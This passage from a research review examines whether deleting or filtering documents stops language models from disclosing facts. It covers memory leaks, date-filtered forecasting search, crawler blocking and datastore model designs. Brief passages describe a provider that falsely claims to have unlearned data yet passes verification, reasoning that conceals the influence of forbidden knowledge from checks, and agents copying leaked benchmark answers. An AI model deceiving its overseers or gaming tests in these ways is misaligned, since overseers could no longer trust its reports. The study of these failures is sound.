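Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute the loss under filtering to weaker permitted pages replacing the forbidden ones, which is hard to reconcile with how the measure works. If a permitted page is third and the filter removes a forbidden page above it, the permitted page moves up to second and its score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Removing other pages can never lower its rank, so a simple filter should leave the score unchanged or raise it slightly, as deletion did. The loss more likely comes from something particular to this setup, such as a filter that blocked too many pages, so other operators would not necessarily lose a fifth of their search quality by filtering.

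### How far the result goes

In *Deletion Isn't Enough*, deletion removed about 97 per cent of the disclosures. The few that remained support the paper's central claim that deleting a record does not guarantee the system will stop stating its content, but they do not show that deletion usually fails. Tavakoli and Sanderson call the numbers illustrative and warn that other systems may produce different ones. The confidence intervals for deletion and filtering overlap, so the test does not establish that filtering leads to more disclosures than deletion.

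The largest group of answers was scored as neither disclosing the fact nor abstaining, and the paper does not describe what those answers contained. Some may have been vague, off-topic or false, or may have denied the question's premise. Others may have disclosed the fact in a way the automatic scoring missed.

This group was almost as large before the pages were removed, so deletion cannot have created most of it. The system stated the target fact for only about one question in six even with the pages in the index. If the scoring missed half of the disclosures in every state, for example, the true rate after deletion would be 1 per cent. Tavakoli and Sanderson recommend checking the scoring against a small set of human labels and reporting its error rates.

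The choice of model probably matters more. Llama-3-8B knows many public facts, as its closed-book results in *Know2Guess* showed, but the instruction to abstain may have kept some of that knowledge out of its replies. The same seems to have happened in Fasolino's test of a similar model. Stronger models do not always comply. Opus 5.5 still answered more than a fifth of Natural Questions correctly from memory under a comparable instruction. By contrast, Raeesi and Roed found parametric leakage of only 0.11 per cent across 12,228 deletions in a model built to keep facts outside its weights.

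The source of the documents partly predicts the risk. Tavakoli and Sanderson expect memory to matter most when a system searches public web pages, because the model has usually trained on the same pages. When a company connects a model to private files it wasn't trained on, the risk comes less from memory than from access controls that miss some copies. Tavakoli and Sanderson cite a user's report that OpenAI's file search returned snippets from a deleted file. If the company has also trained the model on its files, it has to check both the index and the weights. If it uses agents, it also has to check everything their tools read and return.

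### Small rates and large numbers

At a rate of 0.5 per cent, a million questions about removed facts would produce 5,000 disclosures, with a confidence interval of about 2,000 to 14,000. If only one question in a thousand concerns a removed fact, a million questions of all kinds would produce about five disclosures.

The average also doesn't show differences between people. If 200 people request erasure, removal may fail for one of them because the model has memorized that person's conviction and states it to nearly everyone who asks, even though it discloses nothing about the other 199.

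Small tests can easily miss such cases. If the true disclosure rate is 0.5 per cent, a test of 100 independent questions would find no disclosure 61 per cent of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). An auditor would need about 600 questions with no disclosures to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per cent. Those questions would also have to represent the requests the operator receives, including the indirect and hostile wordings that Tavakoli and Sanderson recommend testing.

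### Copies in an assistant's own replies

An assistant's own replies can preserve a fact that the user has asked it to forget, as in Ramesh's bicycle example. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, finds that researchers studying deletion have concentrated on removing information from weights and have paid little attention to deletion that spreads through stored memories. It also notes that a dishonest provider can keep data it claims to have unlearned and still pass a verification check.

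*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples in which ChatGPT and Copilot repeated a fact after the user had asked them to forget it. In a Gemini example, the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still indicated where the user lived.

Ohrimenko then asked models to forget one fact about each of 100 invented people. After the request, GPT-4.1 nano, with the conversation still in its memory, answered 96 per cent of questions about those facts, and GPT-5 nano answered 98.5 per cent. In a second test, on facts about fictitious authors, GPT-5 nano's accuracy rose from 89 to 95 per cent after the request. Ohrimenko suggests that the request may have helped, because it repeated the fact shortly before the question.

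Ohrimenko's alternative records which earlier messages the model read before writing each reply. If the user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply that drew on it, directly or through other replies. Accuracy on the deleted facts fell to 2.5 per cent, close to the 1 to 1.7 per cent that the same models scored with no memory of the conversation. Accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100 per cent.

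Deleting messages by their similarity to the request worked less well. To match the first method on 20 of the invented people, Ohrimenko had to set the similarity threshold so low that accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep fell from 100 to 25.8 per cent.

However, tracking replies does not connect separate messages from the user. Someone who asks the assistant to forget "I live in Paris" may also have mentioned running beside the Seine. The second message did not come from the first, so the record of replies would not identify it for deletion.

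### Facts rebuilt from what remains

*MemCut* focuses on this kind of evidence. It places 456 secrets in 15 fictional conversations, which average 2,893 messages and cover one to three months. About eight messages support each secret without stating it.

In one case, a user wants the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's finance chief. A reader can work this out from four links: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the finance chief. Each link is supported by two messages, either of which is enough, so 2⁴ = 16 different sets of four messages reveal the secret.

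If D is the original disclosure, X everything the system deletes, and S any smallest set of messages that implies the secret, then the system has forgotten it only if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

The deletion must include the disclosure and at least one message from every set of messages that together reveal its content. In the example, deleting both messages about who owns the firm is enough. Deleting one message from each of the four links is not, because the content can still be inferred from the other four.

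The researchers first deleted the disclosure. The system then used the deletion request to search its memory for 20 related messages, and a language model chose ten of them to delete as well. Ten deletions would have been enough for every secret if the system had picked the right messages, since each secret requires deleting three supporting messages on average and never more than five.

Two tests measured recovery, both using a multiple-choice question that let the model decline. Native recovery, which asks the question through the assistant's own search, ranged from 4 to 33 per cent across five memory designs and four models. Residual recovery, which gives the same model all the surviving messages and summaries that derive from the disclosure or its supporting evidence, ranged from 39 to 76 per cent. An audit that only questioned the assistant would therefore miss many secrets that its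 memory could still reveal.

The system often failed to find the messages it needed to delete. In the example, its 20 candidates included only two of the supporting messages, from different links. It deleted both, but the secret could still be recovered. The supporting messages shared names with the request but little of its wording, while many harmless messages resembled the request more closely. In tests on 144 of the secrets, deleting all 20 candidates still left recovery at 43 to 72 per cent across the three memory designs. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from 60 candidates instead of 20 reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

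Residual recovery is a demanding measure, because an ordinary user doesn't receive exactly the right messages together. But someone who asked separately about the firm, its owner and her husband might collect the same evidence. Every secret was also deliberately written so that a reader could derive it from other messages. The results therefore show how poorly these systems remove such evidence when it exists, but not how often real conversations contain it.

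### Copyright takedown

A publisher can object on copyright grounds if a system reproduces an article, but copyright does not protect the facts in it. A system that states those facts in its own words would pass a copyright test, even though it would fail a strict test of disclosure.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) built CoTaEval, an early benchmark for this question, in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. They gave models the opening of a protected text and measured how closely the continuation matched the original. Either the text was in the prompt, as if a search had retrieved it, or they had trained the model on it beforehand. They also checked whether the model could still answer factual questions about the same articles.

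The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on news articles. The win rate is how often a method reduced copying more than another method chosen at random. It therefore depends on which methods are compared and does not measure the share of text kept secret. The fact score measures how well answers to the factual questions match the reference answers.

| Method | Retrieved text: win rate | Retrieved text: fact score | Memorised text: win rate | Memorised text: fact score |
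|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.4% | 53.9 | 19.6% | 40.5 |
| Instruction not to infringe | 59.1% | 54.3 | 54.1% | 33.4 |
| MemFree | 45.7% | 47.3 | 24.8% | 36.2 |
| Random changes to word choice | 46.8% | 19.1 | 28.9% | 3.3 |
| Best unlearning method | not tested | not tested | 66.2% | 28.3 |

MemFree checks each next word and chooses another if it would complete a sequence from the protected text. It clearly reduced copying from retrieved text but did little better than no protection on memorised text. It also misses near-copies, and a misspelling or extra space in the output sometimes let copied text through. Unlearning, which retrains the model to remove the text, reduced copying most but also damaged the model's knowledge of the facts. The instruction appeared to work well on both retrieved and memorised text, but some long copies still got through, and with the larger Llama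 2 70B it raised the win rate on retrieved news only from 15.9 to 28.4 per cent.

*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests only memorised text. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on five old novels, including *Dracula*, and compared three defences. They measured copying with a score that approaches 1 as the model reproduces more of a passage word for word. Without a defence, the average score was 0.263.

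The mildest defence subtracts the predictions of a second model specialised in the novels, and it lowered the score only to about 0.2. The second defence trains the model to prefer refusals over copied passages. It lowered the score to 0.002, but 58 per cent of the answers to ordinary factual questions then became repetitive loops. With another model, Mistral-7B, 10 to 14 per cent of answers did. The third defence reads the model's internal state before it answers and refuses if that state suggests copying. It lowered the score to 0.029, but mostly by refusing broadly, and it blocked 84 per cent of questions asking what happens in a novel.

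Neither benchmark removes an article from a datastore and then checks whether the model can complete it from memory. But they show that a defence has to cover both the datastore and the model's memory, because a method that works on retrieved text may do little about memorised text.

### Erasure when the weights retain the data

European law on erasure developed around search engines. In 2014, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results from searches for their names, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later set out a broader right to erasure, and operators normally have a month to respond to requests. Removing a search result is fairly simple because the index only points to a page elsewhere, but a language model may have learned what the page said.

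Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a model trained on personal data contains that data. The Hamburg and Danish authorities argued that weights record statistical relationships between pieces of words and do not store personal data, even though attacks on a model can recover identifiable information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) considered the question at the Irish authority's request and concluded that such a model cannot always count as anonymous, as Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains. Authorities have to decide case by case, partly based on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. They can also order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

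Germany's data-protection authorities discuss retrieval in DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). They consider it helpful because an operator can easily correct or delete the reference documents. Ideally, they say, all the facts in an answer would come from those documents and the model would supply only the language. But they acknowledge that the model's own knowledge can still enter an answer unintentionally, and that the operator may then need further safeguards. They also hold that adding retrieval does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful.

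## What happens when search is limited by date, publisher or website?

Forecasting researchers limit a model's search by date, news publishers block AI companies' crawlers, and test designers block particular websites. The best evidence is on date limits, and most of it suggests that they work poorly. In one test, date-filtered search results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92 per cent of the questions. When researchers told models to ignore what they remembered, the models kept about half of the advantage that memory gave them.

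### Forecasting tests on past events

A researcher can measure how well a model predicts events by asking it about the future and waiting for the outcome, which may take months or years. Backtesting is quicker because the researcher asks about events that have already happened, and lets the model search only for material from before a chosen date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the model may still have information about the outcome, either because the search returns later material despite the date limit or because the outcome was in its training data.

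The choice of questions can also reveal answers. A researcher in 2025 who used only questions with known answers might include "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" The answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model could deduce this even if the search filter were perfect and the model had no memory of her death.

Most of these tests ask for the probability p that an event will happen. They use the Brier score,

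(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

### Later information in search results

Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Ranking can also reflect later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, which few people would have connected with that date before 6 January 2021. Removing pages that contain later information would not solve the ranking problem, because the article itself may predate the event.

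In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are, using 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. They ran 10 to 20 searches for each question, with Google's date filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model grade about 100 pages per question. At least one page gave strong clues to the outcome for 71 per cent of the questions, and at least one stated the outcome for 41 per cent. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81 and 55 per cent. A forecaster that read only five pages would find fewer leaks.

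Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others showed recent headlines beside an old article or gave a false date for their last update. A page could also reveal an outcome by omission. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether one would begin by 2024.

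El Lahib and colleagues then gave some of the pages to the model gpt-oss-120b and asked it to forecast 93 events that happened after its knowledge cut-off. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that gave strong clues or the answer (lower is better). Nearly all the benefit of retrieval therefore came from leaked information. The improvement would be smaller across a whole test, because the researchers chose only questions whose answer appeared on some page.

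In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared date-filtered search results with results recorded before the event. From 14 September 2026, they saved search results for open questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters on. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from both sets of results.

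| Search results | Questions with outcome revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10 per cent in the first row mostly reflects results that were already public and mistakes by the judging model. Serper's better Brier score could be due to chance, but the other two improvements are statistically significant. Exa's filter failed partly because it removed only results with a later date, and 61 per cent of its results had no date.

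These improvements cannot come from the model remembering the answers. Google released it before the questions opened, and without documents it scored 0.300 across all the questions, worse than answering 50 per cent every time.

A stricter method searches stored copies of pages as they stood on the chosen day. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering agents, reports a check of this method on 150 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. A model beat the market price by 0.052 in Brier score when search was filtered only by publication date, but was level with the market when it searched stored copies. The ranking problem remained with stored copies, as the search still slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent later.

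*FutureSim* (2026) gives its agents an archive of 7.36 million news articles instead of outside search services. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combine an archive with live search. A language model reads the current text of each web page and withholds any page that contains later information or whose timing is unclear. In the runs that used only screened web search, the model withheld 16.0 per cent of 302,561 pages. Even with this screening, retrieval improved the forecasts of all eight models tested.

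In a second, more careful review of 3,087 pages, the reviewer judged that 14 pages it had first passed did disclose later information. If about 0.5 per cent of passed pages contain such information, an agent that receives 20 passed pages has roughly a one in ten chance of receiving at least one that does. The information may be irrelevant to the agent's question, but the reviewer may also have missed some leaks both times.

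### Instructions to ignore what the model knows

Even a perfect search filter would not remove the model's memory of the outcome, so some researchers tell the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 were resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cut-offs and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. A model that could do so should forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap in performance.

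The older questions were not much easier. Early human forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The paper labels the models' figures as results with the instruction, but they probably come from runs without it, because their gap of 0.13 is much larger than the gaps it reports elsewhere with the instruction (0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models).

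A comparison of two models also suggests that remembered outcomes improved scores. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. On questions whose outcomes came after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

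Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in 98.8 per cent of the reasoning models' explanations, yet these models had the larger remaining gap. An operator who checked only whether the written reasoning mentioned forbidden facts could therefore miss their influence on the answer.

Telling a model to use only knowledge from before a given date works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that models changed their answers as intended on 82.5 per cent of questions that asked directly about a later fact, 70.0 per cent of questions about new meanings of words, and only 19.2 per cent of questions that a later event affected indirectly. For example, a model told to use only knowledge from before 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed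 them to 2021.

On these indirect questions, reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time with one prompt, compared with 15.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the two tests measure different things. Gao and colleagues check whether a model switches from one answer to another. The probabilities in Li and colleagues' test can shift partway, so they may still reflect the remembered outcome even when the instruction has had some effect.

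Better prompts can help models keep to a pretended cut-off date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to restate the cut-off and then recall relevant facts from before it. This prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the indirect questions from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent. Asking it to think step by step lowered its score to 25.1 per cent, possibly because this brought later events into its reasoning.

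In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had to deny that 900 historical events had occurred, because each happened after its pretended cut-off. The same prompt raised its success rate from 72.0 to 89.5 per cent. That result may overstate its ability to ignore what it knows, because the right answer under a cut-off was always "no", and a model that denied every event would have scored 100 per cent.

The effect of memory also varies by subject. Li and colleagues' instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics, perhaps because news coverage repeats major political events so often. *WorldReasoner* (2026) reports that models with recent cut-offs looked artificially strong when forecasting without search. But when models ranked possible drug targets, *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found that scores changed little after the models'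 cut-offs, which suggests that the models were judging plausibility rather than remembering the results. Evidence from after the decision date did lift five of the six models clearly above a baseline that used the history of earlier trials.

Researchers can prevent a model from answering from memory by asking only about events after its training cut-off, but published cut-offs are not exact. GPT-4o, with a stated cut-off of October 2023, denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues consider a model's release date a safer limit.

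Other methods change the model or how it generates text. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models from scratch, each on text from before a set year. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) weakens the influence of remembered stock prices as a model writes its answer, without retraining. Its largest average correction to a model's apparent investment returns was −67.1 per cent, which indicates how much memory can inflate returns in a backtest.

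### News publishers that block crawlers

A news publisher can't control what an AI system searches, but it can ask the company that runs the system not to collect its pages. It does this by listing the company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, in a file called robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight AI search tools that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in early 2025. The test used 200 articles from 20 publishers, some of which blocked the tools. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found every article within its first three results, but the AI tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries.

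Publishers that blocked a chatbot did not reliably stop it from identifying their articles. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts whose publishers had blocked it. ChatGPT and Gemini usually gave false attributions for blocked articles. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025), ChatGPT fully identified three of 70, partly identified four, got the other 63 wholly or partly wrong and never declined. Gemini partly identified two of 100, gave wrong answers for 73 and declined 25.

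When a tool answered correctly, its crawler may have ignored the block, the model may have learned the article in training, or the search may have found a copy or a description on another site. The test can identify a copy when the tool links to it. ChatGPT, for example, cited Yahoo News for an article from USA Today, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. But the test cannot show whether the model remembered an article or the crawler ignored the block. To distinguish between these, the researchers would have needed runs with search switched off, or the publishers' records of which crawlers had visited.

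Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, although the articles were behind a paywall and the publisher had blocked Perplexity's crawlers. CJR concludes that Perplexity may have ignored the block. Plagiarism Today states that it did, which goes further than the evidence from the test.

The test also provides little evidence of how much of an article a tool would disclose, because the researchers supplied the text and asked only where it came from. They asked each question once and could not see whether publishers used blocking methods other than robots.txt.

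*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a different design that makes memory an unlikely source of the answers. Over two weeks in February, it put 2,100 questions to six chatbots, all based on same-day BBC News reports. Press Gazette lists the BBC among the publishers that blocked every AI crawler in a survey of large news sites. But other outlets often report the same events, so a correct answer would not show that a chatbot had read the BBC.

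Two commercial studies counted how often AI systems cite publishers. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* found only a weak connection between blocking crawlers and being cited, in a sample of 4 million citations, according to PPC Land. ElBermawy (2026), in *The New Readers*, analysed 31 million citations and concluded that blocking works when AI companies respect it. Blocking had no effect on Grok, DeepSeek or Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results), which together produced about half of the news citations.

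The findings may be compatible, because BuzzStream's sample also included AI Overviews. Both studies come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Neither measures what a system can answer from memory, because their counts would leave out any answer without a citation.

### Separate controls for training and search

Publishers often have to make separate decisions about training and search. OpenAI told CJR that publishers can manage how they appear in its search through its OAI-SearchBot crawler. Search Engine Journal classes another OpenAI crawler, GPTBot, as a training bot, and reports that 62 per cent of leading news sites in a British and American sample blocked it. A publisher that wants to refuse both training and inclusion in ChatGPT's search results has to block both crawlers.

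CJR describes Google-Extended as a way for publishers to block Gemini without affecting their sites' place in Google Search. But CJR later reported testimony in Google's antitrust case revealing that Google can use articles in AI Overviews even if the publisher has opted out of AI training. Microsoft's Copilot uses the same crawler as its Bing search engine, so a publisher that blocks one also blocks the other.

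Blocking GPTBot today may keep a new article out of the next model's training data, but it does not affect text that OpenAI has already collected.

### Test answers on the open web

AI testers commonly block certain websites. Wang, Wang and Deng, for example, reject pages from known prediction-market sites so that agents cannot copy the market's forecast. Tests with fixed answers have a more serious problem called search-time contamination, in which an agent finds the test's questions or answers online.

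*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this on six collections of medical questions. It distinguishes results that lead to a website associated with the test, pages that contain the question, and pages that also contain its answer. Han and colleagues, who described the problem in 2025, had looked only for addresses on Hugging Face, which hosts many test collections. That method misses copies on forums and exam-preparation sites, and counts visits to pages that may not reveal an answer.

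On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found an explicit answer for about a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy on these rose from 19 per cent on the step when it found the answer to 79 per cent on the next, although the researchers counted steps with no prediction as wrong. Pages that contained the question but not the answer did not consistently help.

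Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 percentage points, based on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 per cent overall and 20.8 per cent on the questions without signs of contamination. There were only 77 such questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The estimate also depends on both groups of questions being equally difficult. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the uncontaminated questions.

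For 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent with search turned off altogether, so it could answer nearly all the questions without finding them online. On MedMCQA, however, Tongyi's accuracy fell from 87.3 to 72.5 per cent without search. Some of that drop came from losing leaked answers and some from losing legitimate information, but the test does not separate the two.

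None of these comparisons measures the effect of a blocklist, because the researchers did not block the offending sites and run the same agents again. One result does suggest how much the effect of a restriction depends on the sites it leaves available. The agent Valyu, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to those 100 exam questions, but had a leakage rate of 78 per cent on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

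### Telling memory from a leaky filter

Forecasting tests separate memory from leaks most clearly, because researchers can choose events on either side of a model's knowledge cut-off. In *ForecastGym*, Gemini could not have known the outcomes, so the filtered search must have supplied them. In the comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, the questions were the same and memory is the most likely explanation. The Tow Center had no such control, so its results are good evidence that blocking a crawler does not keep an article out of a tool's answers, but they only weakly support any explanation of why.

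The medical tests show that agents copy answers they find, but the runs without search show that a model may not need to copy them. Even a perfect blocklist would probably have changed Gemini Deep Research's score very little.

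## Can a model be built so that deleting a database entry removes the fact?

Small models can largely be built this way. Raeesi and Roed audited a limited memory language model (LMLM) with 382 million parameters. After they deleted a fact from its database, the model almost never gave the answer with retrieval off. With retrieval on, it still answered between 0.7 and 13.6 per cent of the questions, depending on the database, because similar entries remained.

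To prevent closed-book fallback, a developer has to change what the weights store. They can keep facts out of the weights during training by moving them into a database or by leaving whole subjects out of the training text. They can also try to remove facts from the weights after training.

### A datastore for restricted text

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, built an early version of this design to reduce legal risk. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models only on text unlikely to lead to a copyright claim, such as old books, court decisions and openly licensed code. They put riskier text, including recent books, news articles and private emails, in a datastore that the models consulted only while generating text. If an author objected, developers could remove the book from the datastore without retraining the models.

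The more successful of their two designs does not paste passages into the prompt. Before each new word, it searches the datastore for places where the preceding text resembles the current text, and notes which word came next in each. Those words give a second set of probabilities, which the system mixes with the model's own:

P(y | x) = λ P_LM(y | x) + (1 − λ) P_kNN(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next word, P_LM comes from the model, P_kNN comes from the datastore, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In one example, the model had to continue a sentence about a mass breakout, taken from the sixth Harry Potter novel. The search found a sentence about a man sent to prison without trial, taken from the fourth novel, and that sentence supplied the next word, "Azkaban".

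Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Across eight kinds of text that differed from the training data, the model averaged 19.0 alone and 12.0 with the datastore. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, averaged 11.3, so the datastore closed 91 per cent of the gap between the two models. Pasting passages from the datastore into the prompt instead closed 27 per cent.

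The removal test measured how well the model predicted each Harry Potter novel with and without the other six in the datastore. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other novels, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with no datastore. Removing the novels therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the datastore's benefit. The rest presumably came from similarities between these novels and other books in the datastore.

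The test measures how well the model predicts wording, and a model that predicts a novel's wording poorly might still be able to state its plot. Removing a book from the datastore guarantees that it no longer contributes to any answer, but another book there may describe the same events.

Min and colleagues also sorted documents by licence, which is of limited use to someone who wants a personal fact erased. They did not filter out personal information, and court decisions and other legal texts made up more than a quarter of the training text in their main tests. A person's conviction could therefore be in the weights, and deleting datastore entries would not remove it from there.

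### Facts as database lookups

LMLMs separate facts from wording within each sentence. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) introduced them as "large memory" models, and later work calls them "limited memory" models. The paper's example is the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". The general knowledge that a person has a mother, a birthplace and a date of birth helps a model with many other sentences, but the particular date, place and name help with very few, so they go into the database.

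The first step is to mark such facts in the training text. GPT-4o marked 1,000 documents, and two smaller models then learned from these, one to discard poor markings and the other to mark the rest of the text. Each marked fact becomes a database entry consisting of an entity, a relation and a value. The text itself gains a lookup just before the fact. Slightly simplified, the Napoleon sentence now begins:

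Napoleon was born on [lookup (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15th, 1769] August 15th, 1769 in …

The second step is training. A language model normally learns by predicting every word in its training text, but an LMLM skips the values that the lookups return. If M is the set of positions those values occupy, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t; θ), summed over every position t not in M,

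where x_t is the word at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The model still has to predict the query, so it learns when to look something up and what to ask for. It also has to predict the date in the sentence itself, but it can copy that from the returned value just before it. Training therefore gives it little reason to store the date.

In the third step, the trained model writes text until it needs such a fact, then writes a query. The database returns the value of the entry closest in meaning to the query, if the match is good enough, and the model continues from there. If someone deletes the entry for Napoleon's birth date, the query should find nothing.

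The method depends on each fact being marked. If the marking model failed to mark "Corsica", the LMLM would learn that fact from the sentence in the usual way. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 124 to 382 million parameters, on about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia. This text yielded 54.6 million database entries. They then asked the models to write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. The share was 31.9 per cent for the largest LMLM, 14.0 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, and 34.0 per cent for Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters.

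With the database off, the LMLM's score fell by 19.1 points to 12.8 per cent. The drop shows that it depended on the database, but is weak evidence of how much it had memorised, because the ordinary model scored hardly any better. T-REx is a more informative test, in which a model completes short statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …", where the answer is "actor". The LMLM completed 58.1 per cent correctly with the database and 38.5 per cent without it, while the ordinary model completed 52.0 per cent. The LMLM had evidently memorised less than the ordinary model, but could still complete more than a third of the statements without the database. Some of those answers were probably guesses, since "actor" is a reasonable guess for a person with a Wikipedia page.

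### Forgetting invented authors

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors with 20 questions on each. They taught an ordinary Llama model with 1 billion parameters about the authors through database lookups, then deleted the entries for 5 per cent of the material, equivalent to ten authors. After the deletion, TOFU's statistical test found no significant difference (p > 0.05) between this model and one that had never learned about those authors. The model also performed as well as before on everything else. NPO, a leading method for removing facts from weights, made the model worse at other tasks.

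Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The authors are also fictional, so the Llama model could not have known about them beforehand. The result is therefore evidence that the method can keep new facts out of the weights, but not that an operator could add a database to an existing model and then delete what the model already knew.

### Queries taken from the model's internal state

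An LMLM can look up only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, and a poorly worded query may miss the right entry. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removes the written query. To look up a fact, the model produces a marker, and the system searches with the model's internal state at that point, which is a long list of numbers. The database returns the closest match, which can be any short piece of text.

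Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters. The table compares a 360-million-parameter version, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. For the last column, they prevented the model from producing the marker, so it had to answer from its weights.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM, database on | Co-LMLM, database off |
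|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA (including obscure subjects) | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| T-REx (completing statements) | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Biographies (share of claims supported) | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

Feldman and colleagues take the drop between the last two columns as proof that the knowledge has moved from the weights to the database, but most of that drop reflects facts that a model this small would never have memorised. Comparing Co-LMLM without its database to the ordinary model better shows what Co-LMLM's weights lack. Co-LMLM scored half as much on TriviaQA and a third less on T-REx, which supports the claim. On PopQA the two were almost level, probably because the ordinary model had memorised so little about obscure subjects that many of its correct answers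 were guesses. In the biographies, Co-LMLM without its database was more accurate than the ordinary model, perhaps because its claims were vaguer.

With the database on, the 360-million-parameter model scored about as well on SimpleQA Verified as GPT-4o mini. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. It also sometimes didn't look up a fact when it should have, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

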